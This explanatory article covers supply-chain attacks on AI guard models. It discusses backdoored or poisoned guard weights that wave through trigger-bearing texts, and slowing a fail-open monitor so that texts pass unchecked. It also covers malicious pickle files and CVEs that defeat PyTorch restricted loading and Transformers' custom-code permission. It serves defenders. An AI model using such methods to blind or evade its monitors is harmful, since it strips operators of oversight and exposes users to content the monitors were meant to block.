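# Supply-chain attacks on AI guard models: tampered weights, poisoned repositories and hidden backdoors

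## Guard models and the parts they are made of

A guard model is a machine-learning model that scores or labels the inputs or outputs of another AI system, so that software can block the harmful ones or hold them for review. For instance, a company with a customer-service chatbot may pass each incoming message through a guard model before the chatbot receives it, and each reply before it reaches the customer. The screening system, called the monitor, consists of the guard model, a score threshold, and the software that runs the model and acts on the result.

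Organisations that operate monitors commonly download the guard model and most of the surrounding software instead of writing them. A supply-chain attacker exploits this by altering something the operator will later install, such as the model's files, the data used to create them or a software package they need, rather than attacking the operator's own systems. How much this tampering can achieve depends on how the guard model reaches its verdict and how many parties handle its parts.

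### Scores, thresholds and errors

Given a text x, a guard model computes a score s(x), usually between 0 and 1, and the monitor blocks the text if s(x) reaches the threshold τ. The arithmetic is easy to write out for Shieldstral, a small guard model from the French company Mistral AI. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, give the model an instruction about strictness, one yes-or-no question (whether the content promotes violence, say) and the content itself. The model assigns a raw number to every word that could come next. The software keeps two of these numbers, a for "yes" and b for "no", and computes

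s(x) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

The score depends only on the difference between a and b. If they are equal, the score is 0.5. If "yes" leads by 1, the score is about 0.73, and if "no" leads by 1, it is about 0.27. Calvi and colleagues set τ at 0.5, so the monitor blocks a text whenever "yes" leads or ties. Raising τ to 0.8 would let a text with a score of 0.73 through.

Of the eleven guard models that Calvi and colleagues compare, eight return a label in words, some with a written explanation, and three return a numerical score. A label still depends on a cut-off, but the operator has less control over where it lies. Qwen3Guard, from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, sorts texts into "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". The operator decides whether "controversial" counts as harmful, and so in effect chooses between two thresholds.

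A monitor makes a false negative when it lets a harmful text through and a false positive when it blocks a harmless one. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) measured both for 33 systems. A leading system, the largest Qwen3Guard model, caught 94.9% of 1,100 harmful prompts and flagged none of 300 harmless ones when its "controversial" label was counted as harmful.

Results were far worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model ignore its rules. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of the harmful ones but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. The second figure is high partly because Waibl and colleagues label an innocent question in jailbreak wording as harmless, while detectors of this kind respond largely to the wording. Still, even an untampered guard model makes errors, at rates that vary with the type of prompt, and an operator looking for signs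 of tampering has to distinguish them from these ordinary errors.

### The open guard models of late 2026

Several large developers publish guard models with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters, the learned numbers that determine the model's output. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists Llama Guard 4 as the latest release, with 12 billion parameters and the ability to check both text and images. Meta also offers a small detector for prompt attacks. It processes at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page recommends splitting longer prompts into segments.

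OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the developer who deploys it writes the policy, and the model reasons about whether a text violates that policy. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page lists ShieldGemma 1 for text, in three sizes up to 27 billion parameters, and ShieldGemma 2 for images. IBM's newest guard model, Granite Guardian 4.1, dates from April 2026 and has 8 billion parameters, according to Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* page. Qwen (2025) released Qwen3Guard in September 2025, and its smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, can run on very modest hardware.

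New entrants keep arriving. Mistral AI released Shieldstral on August 4, 2026, and the trust-and-safety company Zentropi followed in October with CoPE-B-S1.

All these publishers use Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a public site for downloading models). Each project there has a repository, a named folder that holds its files and their history. The models are usually available elsewhere too. Qwen also publishes on ModelScope, a Chinese hub. Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer, distributes Granite Guardian through its own library. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) lists three options for customers: the weights, a ready-made container image, or a service that Zentropi runs. NVIDIA also hosts Llama Guard 4 as a service, with a notice that it neither owns nor developed the model.

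Meta and Google require users to accept a licence before downloading their models. For Google's *ShieldGemma 2*, users log in and accept the terms on the model card page, and the hub then grants access immediately. Accepting the licence gives users no assurance about the files they download.

### From publisher to deployment

Many people handle a guard model before it screens anything, as the path of Granite Guardian shows. Each stage of that path produces or changes some artifacts, which are the files from which an operator builds the monitor.

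To train its guard models, IBM took prompts from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of conversations with AI assistants, and had two language models, its own Granite and Mistral AI's Mixtral, write responses. Annotators at a contractor, DataForce, labelled the pairs of prompts and responses for various risks, and IBM added synthetic examples. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark paper, lists hh-rlhf among the training data for Google's ShieldGemma and the first three versions of Meta's Llama Guard, so a flaw in the dataset could reach guard models from three companies.

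Mistral AI relied on outside data even more heavily, taking about 45 million of Shieldstral's 54 million training samples from open-source text datasets. Calvi and colleagues note that many public safety datasets contain wrong labels, and they used another language model to filter the data. They also report that before this training, the underlying Ministral model flagged none of the violations in a validation set. A monitor running those original weights would still start up and return verdicts, but it would never flag a violation.

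IBM then uploads the files. The page for an earlier version, *granite-guardian-3.1-8b*, shows five contributors and twelve recorded changes, including an edit to the configuration file after the first upload. The weights are in safetensors, a format that, unlike the older pickle format, holds no executable code. People outside the publishing company can also contribute to a repository. A Hugging Face employee made the latest edit to Google's ShieldGemma 2 card, correcting a class name. IBM cryptographically signs its Granite language models, the family on which it builds Guardian, and its *Granite trust, safety and security* page says the signatures can be used to verify where a model came from.

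Third parties often convert or compress the models that publishers upload. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. QuantFactory's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B-GGUF* is one such copy of Qwen's smallest guard model, and similar copies of Granite Guardian exist. An operator who uses one of these copies runs weights that the original publisher never produced or tested.

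Other developers build new models on top of existing guard models. mxguru1 (2026) made *master-chief-guardian-8b-v1* by adapting Granite Guardian 3.3 with 3,050 training examples, and warns against expecting it to work beyond the simulated attacks in that set. The project has four repositories, one each for the finished model, the training data, a set of harmless calibration examples, and an adapter, which is a small file of add-on weights that changes the behaviour of a larger model. IBM also publishes adapters for more specific tasks.

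Downloading and loading a guard model usually takes a few lines of code. IBM's quick-start example requests Granite Guardian 3.3 by name but doesn't specify a revision (an exact saved state of the repository), so the hub delivers whatever the repository holds that day. The loading software also fetches the tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces the model processes, and a configuration file with the model's dimensions and settings.

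A guard model also comes with a chat template, a small script that arranges text into the form the model expects. This script can also set what the model judges. Granite Guardian's template inserts the criterion, so the same weights look for jailbreaks under one setting and for unsupported factual claims under another. Qwen3Guard's template contains the classification instruction itself, according to the *Qwen3Guard* page from Mozilla.ai, which maintains a common interface to many guard models. Someone can therefore change what the model is asked to judge by editing the template, without touching the weights. IBM warns that departing from the prescribed template may produce unsafe outputs, and OpenAI similarly warns on its *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* card that the model will not work correctly outside its own response format.

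The operator next chooses a threshold, ideally with calibration data, a set of example texts whose correct verdicts are known. *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026) shows Java developers how to do this step, with one check before the chatbot and another after it. Even a legitimate upgrade can change the error rates, so a threshold tested on one model version may not suit the next. Granite Guardian 4.1 detects faulty tool calls better than version 3.3, but in the faster of its two modes, its F1 score (a measure that falls with both missed harms and false alarms) on unfamiliar safety data fell from 0.81 to 0.79.

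In the last stage, serving, a framework such as vLLM or SGLang keeps the model in memory and answers requests. A gateway, the software that handles the chatbot's traffic, sends each text to the guard model and enforces the verdict. Operators often package all this in a container image, a single file with a program and everything it needs. The software packages that the guard model needs to run are called dependencies. IBM's short quick-start script imports four outside packages (PyTorch, Transformers, vLLM and Jinja2), most of which need further packages.

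### The parts of one deployment

A monitor's supply chain is the people, organisations, files and services that its parts pass through before they run. Its attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could change what the monitor does. The table shows both for a hypothetical company that downloads Granite Guardian from Hugging Face by name, adds an adapter, and runs the model with vLLM in a container behind a gateway. The last column covers the case where the company checks only whether the service starts and returns verdicts, a low standard that is easy to settle for.

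| Part | What it does | Who can change it | Would the operator notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the verdict on each text | People with write access to the repository; makers of compressed copies | Unlikely. Altered weights load normally, and tests reveal a change only on the kinds of text they include |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into numbered pieces | People with write access to the repository; makers of converted copies | Yes, if every verdict turns to nonsense; probably not, if the change affects few texts |
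| Configuration | Sets dimensions, special markers and loading options | People with write access; outsiders whose proposed edits they accept | Yes, if loading fails; otherwise seldom |
| Chat template | Puts the text and the question into the expected form | People with write access; makers of converted copies; the company's own developers | Seldom. Verdicts keep arriving in the usual format |
| Custom code | Loads models that standard software does not support | People with write access to the repository | Only at first. The company consents once, in its own settings, and later edits need no new consent |
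| Adapter | Modifies the model's behaviour with add-on weights | The adapter's author, who may have no tie to IBM | Unlikely, for the same reasons as with the main weights |
| Calibration data | Helps to set the threshold or to compress the model | Whoever collects, hosts or edits the examples | The company sees the resulting threshold but not whether bad examples shifted it |
| Framework | Loads the model and answers requests | Its maintainers and those of every dependency | It may see a new version number; few operators read the new code |
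| Gateway | Sends texts to the model and enforces verdicts | Its maintainers; the company's administrators | Yes, if traffic stops. A skipped check shows up only if someone compares texts received with texts scored |
| Container image | Packages the software, sometimes with the weights | The image's publisher; anyone with access to the publishing account | Not if the company requests it by a label that can move to a new image |

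Custom code is the one part that this company could probably do without, since IBM's example loads Granite Guardian with standard software. Other guard models need it. Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that judges a reply piece by piece as the chatbot writes it. According to Mozilla.ai's *Qwen3Guard-Stream* page, this version loads as remote code, meaning program files from the model's repository. The movable label in the last row is also common. The Hugging Face page for OpenAI's larger guard model suggests an SGLang image labelled "latest", which is whichever build SGLang's developers last published under that label.

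Five of the ten parts (the weights, tokenizer, configuration, template and custom code) usually sit in one repository, so an attacker who steals one account with write access can change all of them. The framework and the container image have different maintainers on different sites, so an operator's reasons for trusting IBM do not apply to them. An operator who rents the monitor as a hosted service does not have to handle the files, but the host still has to get them from somewhere, and the operator can no longer inspect what the host runs.

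## What changes when the tampered model is the monitor

Attackers can tamper with a monitor in two ways. In a machine takeover, the altered part contains code that runs when the operator installs or loads it, giving the attacker access to whatever that machine can reach. In verdict tampering, the monitor keeps answering on an uncompromised machine but labels some harmful texts safe or some harmless texts harmful.

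Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), issued with agencies from seven other countries, also distinguishes malicious code packed into a saved model from model poisoning, which alters the model's behaviour. Poisoning may degrade the model in general, weaken it on one category of data, or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the output of an otherwise normal model. An operator would probably notice if a guard model became worse at everything, but one that became worse only at recognising threats of violence, for example, could run for a long time before anyone noticed.

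An attacker who can run code on the monitor's machine can copy traffic and steal keys as well as rewrite verdicts. Altered weights can only change the score or label that the model returns, and the attacker gains nothing until someone sends a harmful text that the altered model misses. But changing verdicts this way starts no suspicious program and opens no network connection, so ordinary security tools have little to find.

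In evasion, by contrast, the attacker words a text so that an unaltered monitor misjudges it, much as spammers word messages to get past a filter. The 4.7% of harmful jailbreaks that Lakera Guard missed in *BELLS-O* are evasions. NIST, the US standards institute, also lists evasion, poisoning and supply-chain attacks separately in its taxonomy, according to the OECD.

An operator can't tell tampering from evasion from a single harmful text marked "safe". Scoring the same text with a clean copy of the model, using the same template and threshold, helps distinguish them. If the clean copy catches the text, something in the deployment has changed. If it misses the text too, evasion or an ordinary error is more likely. The comparison fails if someone poisoned the model before its publisher released it, because every copy then has the same flaw.

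### Why a tampered monitor can be worse than none

A company with a tampered monitor may be worse off than one whose chatbot is unscreened. The monitor has access to the chatbot's traffic and often holds credentials. Its lack of alerts reassures people, and having a monitor gives them a reason to relax other checks. Each of these reasons applies only under certain conditions, some of which an operator can change.

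A monitor has to read the traffic it checks. MuleSoft's *Azure Content Safety Policy* describes a typical arrangement, in which gateway software sends each prompt to a Microsoft moderation service and can do the same with each reply, except for replies that the chatbot streams piece by piece. Reading the texts does little harm if the monitor cannot send them anywhere. A guard model needs no internet connection to compute a score, so an operator can download the weights in advance and run the model in a container with no outgoing network access, which leaves stolen conversations no direct way out. The gateway cannot be isolated this completely because it has to reach the chatbot, and a hosted monitor receives the texts by design. Isolation also does not stop a tampered model from returning a false "safe", because the operator has to keep the channel for verdicts open.

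A guard model doesn't need credentials, but the software around it often does. MuleSoft's gateway stores a key for the moderation service. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library tells developers to replace the client they use to call OpenAI's models with one that also runs the checks, so the library handles the developer's API key as well as the inputs and outputs. Attackers have compromised software in similar positions, including the security scanner Trivy and the model gateway LiteLLM.

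The usual remedy is least privilege, giving each component only the permissions its task requires. An operator can run the guard model in its own process, under an account that cannot open the customer database, and issue the gateway a key that works only for moderation. A thief could still use that key, but only to make moderation requests. Credentials are therefore a weakness in how many systems are deployed rather than in monitors themselves.

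The evidence that people take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety comes mostly from medicine. *Deciding with the machine* gives the example of a novice nurse who delays reporting a patient's decline because the system flagged nothing. In an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that participants missed 28.7% more errors when the software failed to warn them than when they had no software. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that the tendency is reportedly strongest when a machine classifies a case as normal, and that people are least likely to catch the errors of a system that has generally been reliable. A guard model with a backdoor would be reliable on everything except the attacker's texts.

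The prescribing experiment also supports the case for having a monitor. Correct advice cut errors by 58.8%, while incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. If those averages held for any mixture of good and bad advice, the software would do net harm only when it was wrong in more than about 40% of cases (58.8 divided by the sum of the two figures). Few operators would keep a monitor that was wrong that often. But an attacker chooses the cases, and the monitor may be wrong nearly every time on texts that contain the trigger. It is uncertain how far the clinical results apply to guard models, because many monitors have no human reader and software passes every text that the guard model does not flag.

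The last premise is that people relax other checks once a monitor exists. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans for Claude Code, its programming agent. In this mode, a classifier decides which actions to stop, instead of the user having to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a good reason for the change, which is that users had been approving 97% of requests and auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the weakness of manual review to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

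Replacing a weak check with a better one makes sense as long as the better one works. Anthropic's comparison covers a working classifier, not one that someone has altered after users have stopped looking. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the classifier may let some risky actions through and still recommends isolated environments. But someone has to configure isolation for each new capability, so operators are tempted to drop it too.

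### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose a guard model misses 5% of harmful texts and a second check misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

or 0.5%. Of 10,000 harmful texts, 50 get through. Now suppose an attacker disables the guard model for texts with a certain feature. Only the second check still works on those texts, so 10% of them get through, or 1,000 in 10,000. That is twenty times as many. The factor is 1 divided by the guard model's own miss rate, so operators lose most when someone disables a good model. With a guard model that missed only 1%, the increase would be a hundredfold.

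An operator who watches only the overall share of harmful texts that get through could miss this. If 1% of harmful texts have the feature, and the attacker's success rate with those texts rises from 0.5% to 10%, the overall share rises only from 0.5% to just under 0.6%.

But 10% would also get through if the company had never installed a guard model, so disabling the model only removes its benefit for those texts. The extra harm comes from the relaxed checks. Say the company trusts its guard model and loosens the second check until it misses 30%. While the guard model works, 1.5% of harmful texts get through (0.05 × 0.30), still far less than 10%. Once an attacker disables it, 30% get through, three times as many as with no guard model and the original second check.

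### Checks that fail together

Multiplying the two miss rates is valid only if a harmful text that gets past one check is no more likely than other harmful texts to get past the other. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 560 actions by AI agents that a monitor should have blocked. A set of fixed text rules missed 13.4% and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that multiplication predicts. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% should have missed 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%. The tests did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks, and one who knew the fixed rules could evade them.

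The problem is worse when models share a base model or a developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that those from the same company, or with the same base architecture, were more likely to give the same wrong answers. Two Llama models, one of which Meta appears to have built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

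Buying from another supplier helps less than one might expect, because accurate models tend to share errors across suppliers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that when leading models chose the better of two answers, their errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between providers, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. (A correlation of 0 means no linear association between the errors, and 1 means the models err on exactly the same items.) The correlation was only 0.07 when a leading model was paired with an open-weight model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared errors across vendors, and even across two kinds of judge.

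Adding more models does not solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate logically. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. For k models with average error correlation φ, Kohli estimates the number of independent votes as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

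With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives about 2.2. Adding more models at the same correlation never raises the number above 2.6.

The same kind of correlation can be put into the two-check example. If the checks miss shares p and q of harmful texts, both miss

pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The table applies this formula to the guard model that misses 5% and the second check that misses 10%. The correlations come from a different task, so the results show only how sensitive the total is to correlation.

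| Relation between the two checks | Harmful texts that get through |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.5% |
| Error correlation of 0.07 | 1.0% |
| Error correlation of 0.42 | 3.2% |
| The second check misses everything that the guard model misses | 5% |
| An attacker disables the guard model, and the second check still works | 10% of the affected texts |
| One backdoor disables both checks | up to 100% of the affected texts |

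The last row matters most for supply-chain attacks. Suppose an operator uses Granite Guardian and, as a second check, master-chief-guardian-8b-v1, which is adapted from it. A backdoor in IBM's weights might survive the adaptation and disable both. A guard model of different origin would not inherit that backdoor, even if it misclassified the same texts, because models can make similar errors without sharing any files. A second supplier may therefore protect better against tampering than against evasion. Guard models trained on the same data, as ShieldGemma and early versions of Llama Guard were with hh-rlhf, would still share a weakness.

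A second model can also expose tampering, because the compromised model's outputs may start to differ from the second model's. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends comparing models for this reason, but says the cost may make this impractical for lower-risk systems.

### Blocking or passing traffic when the monitor fails

Operators must also decide whether to let texts through unchecked (fail open) or block them (fail closed) when the guard model crashes or takes too long.

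Products differ in what they do by default when a safety check fails to run. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter in Azure OpenAI is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the developer has to check the result for an error message. OpenAI's Guardrails library also continues by default and reports that the check found no violation, but developers can switch on a strict mode that raises an error instead. MuleSoft's gateway blocks the request unless the operator sets it to fail open, in which case it marks the affected responses so that operators can find them.

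If a monitor fails open, an attacker can bypass it by slowing it down, without changing any verdicts. MuleSoft's default time limit is five seconds, so under that setting, a longer delay in the moderation service has the same effect as switching it off. Slowdowns also happen in ordinary operation. DigitalOcean's *Guardrails Service Disruption Impacting Customers* (2025) records one in which engineers had to fix delays in the guardrail service.

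Failing closed removes that opening, but it also lets anyone who can stop the guard model stop the chatbot. A few unscreened minutes may do less harm than an outage if the chatbot only answers questions about opening hours, but blocking is usually safer for an agent that can delete files or send payments. Verdict tampering triggers neither setting, because the altered model still answers on time and without an error.

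### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Security software can do great damage even when no one has attacked it. On July 19, 2024, the US company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its Falcon sensor, which monitors computers for signs of attack. The update crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024).

The file at fault contained detection rules, which are data rather than program code. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for this type of rule listed 21 input fields, while the sensor supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules and the company's tests accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed to read it. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. An automated validator had approved the file because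 its checks were also based on 21 inputs.

The sensor could bring down the whole computer because part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike defends this placement by saying it lets the sensor see activity across the system and block malicious programs. A guard model rarely needs such privileges. If it crashes in its own container, the other programs on the machine can keep running, though the chatbot will stop if the gateway blocks requests when the guard model is unavailable.

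CrowdStrike had also released the rules without a staged rollout. It now sends new ones to a small group of machines first, and customers can choose when and where to install them. Operators can likewise try a new version of a guard model on a small share of traffic before relying on it. Such a trial can reveal crashes, slowdowns and a jump in false positives, but it would not reveal a backdoor unless the trigger happened to appear in that traffic.

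## Model files that can run code when loaded

An attacker can take over a machine through the guard model's files. Some file formats store code along with the model's weights, and software runs that code when it loads the file.

### How a program rebuilds a model from a file

A trained model is stored in a computer's memory as an object that combines the weights with the settings and program parts that use them. Serialization turns this object into a file, and deserialization turns the file back into an object. Developers do this so they can save a model after training and load it later instead of training it again (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*).

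Pickle is Python's built-in serialization format. The machine-learning library PyTorch uses it by default for saving and loading, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. IBM's quick-start script for Granite Guardian imports PyTorch. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Most instructions create simple objects such as numbers, text and lists, but some tell Python to find a function by name and call it. Complex objects need these calls, for example to arrange stored numbers into an array of the right shape.

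Whoever makes a pickle file chooses which functions run during loading, and ordinary pickle loading will call almost any function on the machine. Harmful code would therefore run before the guard model had scored any text. Python's documentation warns users to unpickle only data they trust. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* states that "Pytorch models are programs" and equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code.

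Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as an alternative. A safetensors file starts with a header that describes each array of weights and where to find it, followed by the numbers. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function.

Casey and colleagues note that a safetensors file cannot store the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers and calculations that turns weights into a working model. The loader still needs code for the architecture, which usually comes from an installed library that follows the repository's configuration file, and sometimes from program files in the repository.

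Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that the safetensors library did not check the header closely enough against the size of the data. In the version audited, a file could contain extra material and still count as valid, so two programs might read different models from it. Exploiting this would not run code, but an operator could have tested one guard model and deployed another from the same file.

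Researchers disagree about some of the other formats. Casey and colleagues list eight and mark only safetensors as safe. They mark ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, as unsafe. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) accept that someone could abuse ONNX in particular settings but say that nobody has observed a real attack. They report that almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle.

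### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues counted file formats on Hugging Face in March 2025. Among repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, 44.9% contained pickle files, and users downloaded the pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%).

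The two studies counted differently, so these figures do not show a fall from 45% to 9% in little more than a year. Kellas and colleagues included both old and new repositories and identified pickle files by their extension. Qin and colleagues counted only new repositories, and where the hub had no scan result for a file, they checked whether it used pickle. The most likely explanation is that most developers who start a repository today avoid pickle, while many older repositories still in use contain it.

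Users who download only from well-known publishers can still encounter pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found more than 500 pickle-only models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. In the newer sample, the most popular pickle file came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Many repositories hold the same model in both pickle and safetensors formats, because developers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle copy for older software. Kellas and colleagues put downloads of such repositories at 1.7 billion a month. An operator who sees a safetensors file on the page still has to make sure that the software loads that file rather than the pickle copy, which they can do by setting the loader to accept only safetensors.

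### Restricted loading

Restricted loading makes pickle safer by limiting which functions a file can call. PyTorch's "weights_only" setting allows only a short list of functions needed to rebuild plain arrays of weights, and stops with an error if the file contains a call to any other function.

PyTorch introduced the setting in 2022 but left it off by default. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the developer mikaylagawarecki announced that it would be turned on by default. The announcement called ordinary pickle loading "inherently unsafe" and cited a case at ByteDance, where an intern had sabotaged training runs by inserting code into saved models. The new default took effect in version 2.6, released on January 29, 2025, and PyTorch (2025) described it as an important security improvement.

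The restriction also blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the restricted loader would reject. Users can add functions to the permitted list, but they must decide for themselves which ones are harmless.

Some libraries switch off PyTorch's default restriction on loading pickle files. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this so that its own models keep loading. An operator who upgraded PyTorch and never changed the setting could therefore still be loading pickle files without any restriction.

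*PickleBall* builds a list of permitted functions for each library by analysing the library's source code to find which functions its models need. In tests it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. PyTorch's loader loaded 22% fewer of the harmless models, but about one in five still failed to load with PickleBall. If a guard model's publisher also offers it as safetensors, switching to that format is simpler.

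### Permission for code from a repository

Hugging Face's two main loading libraries are Transformers, for text models, and Diffusers, for image, video and audio models. Both are supposed to run a repository's custom code only if the user sets the option "trust_remote_code". If the option isn't set, Diffusers stops and shows the user where to inspect the code (Zaban and Shani, 2026, *FaceHugger*).

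PyTorch has tightened its own function for loading models from code repositories in the same way. Through version 2.10, it downloaded code from an unfamiliar repository with only a warning. According to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0*, the next version prompts the user to confirm first.

A user who allows custom code to run is protected only by their own review of it, and few users have the time or skill to review it well. Refusing is easier, and Granite Guardian users lose nothing by doing so. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard cannot load without custom code, so its operators have to read the files or trust Qwen.

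### Flaws in the safeguards

Since April 2025, researchers have repeatedly found ways around both restricted loading and the custom-code permission. The table lists the affected versions and each flaw's number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

| Flaw | Made public | Safeguard that failed | Affected software | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | April 2025 | Restricted loading | PyTorch before 2.6.0 | 2.6.0 |
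| CVE-2026-24747 | January 2026 | Restricted loading | PyTorch before 2.10.0 | 2.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-4372 | May 2026 | Custom-code permission | Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, if the optional "kernels" package is installed | 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804 and CVE-2026-44513 | May 2026 | Custom-code permission | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-80047 | September 2026 | Custom-code permission (files saved, not run) | Transformers 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 | No fix as of September 1, 2026 |

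The finder's report on the April 2025 flaw, reproduced in CERT.dk's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), showed that a model file could run code even under restricted loading, which PyTorch's documentation had presented as safe. The developers of the serving framework vLLM had relied on that assurance when they switched restricted loading on in response to an earlier flaw. Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* records that this did not solve the problem on PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, so an operator could have installed the corrected vLLM and remained exposed through an old copy of PyTorch.

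PyTorch 2.6 is no longer new enough either. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) describes a later flaw in which a malicious file could corrupt memory and possibly run code despite the restriction. Operators who get PyTorch from a Linux distribution may not have the fix. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page lists the 2.6.0 package in the "trixie" release as vulnerable.

On June 4, 2026, the security company Pluto Security published details of a flaw in Transformers. Loading a model normally could run an attacker's code even if the user had left the custom-code permission off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). Storing the weights as safetensors would not have helped, because the flaw was in how the library handled a repository's configuration.

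Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* counts 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions in about six months. The number of machines at risk is much smaller, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and the flaw required the "kernels" package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto Security says "kernels" is common on servers with graphics processors, which tend to hold the most valuable credentials. Operators often run guard models on such servers. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, while Pluto Security traces the flaw back only to 4.56.0. In either case, upgrading to 5.3.0 or later removes the flaw.

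Hugging Face released the fix within ten days of the report, but the public CVE entry appeared 81 days after the fix. Until then, the only notice to users was one line in the release notes that mentioned a security vulnerability among other changes. Nearly three months after the fix, about 23% of weekly installations were still of vulnerable versions. Operators who wait for a security advisory before upgrading would have gone without the fix for at least 81 days.

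Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, published the details of the Diffusers flaws on July 27. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, traces them all to one design mistake, checking for permission at one step and loading the code at another. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the loading step. OSV's catalogue entries rate the flaws as high in severity, at 7.5 out of 10 in *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) and 8.8 in *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026).

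Text guard models have little need for Diffusers, but Zaban and Shani also reported a related flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face has acknowledged. It affects users who have already given permission to run a repository's code, because that code can change between their approval and the download. Zaban and Shani recommend pinning the download to an exact revision.

The most recent flaw in the table is less severe. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) found that one loading function saves a repository's custom code to the user's disk before asking for consent. If the user declines, the library does not run the code, but the files stay in a cache that later loads may use. CERT/CC advises users not to call this function on untrusted repositories, and to inspect or clear the cache periodically. Upgrading to Transformers 5.3.0 to fix the June flaw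 does not fix this one.

Pluto Security concludes that operators should treat loading any model as running code, whatever the settings. This is a sound rule for designing a deployment, but the settings still help. Restricted loading blocks a crude malicious pickle, so an attacker needs a flaw that the operator has not yet patched. In case the settings fail, Pluto Security recommends loading models in an isolated container with no credentials and no outgoing network access. An operator who already runs the guard model in such a container only has to make sure that the model is also loaded there, and not first on a developer's laptop or a build server.

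### How hub scanners work

A scanner examines a model file before anyone loads it. Hugging Face runs a scanner called PickleScan on the pickle files in its repositories and shows the result on each file's page. PickleScan finds the functions a file would import and compares their names with lists.

A scanner that uses a denylist flags only functions known to be dangerous, so it misses dangerous functions that nobody has classified yet. An allowlist scanner catches these because it flags every function not known to be safe. But it also flags harmless functions missing from its list, and machine-learning libraries contain a great many that no general list covers.

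Qin and colleagues measured false alarms on about 700 harmless pickle files from Hugging Face. Fickling, which uses an allowlist, flagged 99.6% of the files it could analyse. ModelScan, which uses a denylist, flagged 4.2%, but it failed to analyse about 30% of the test files. PickleScan, which uses both kinds of list, flagged 25.4%.

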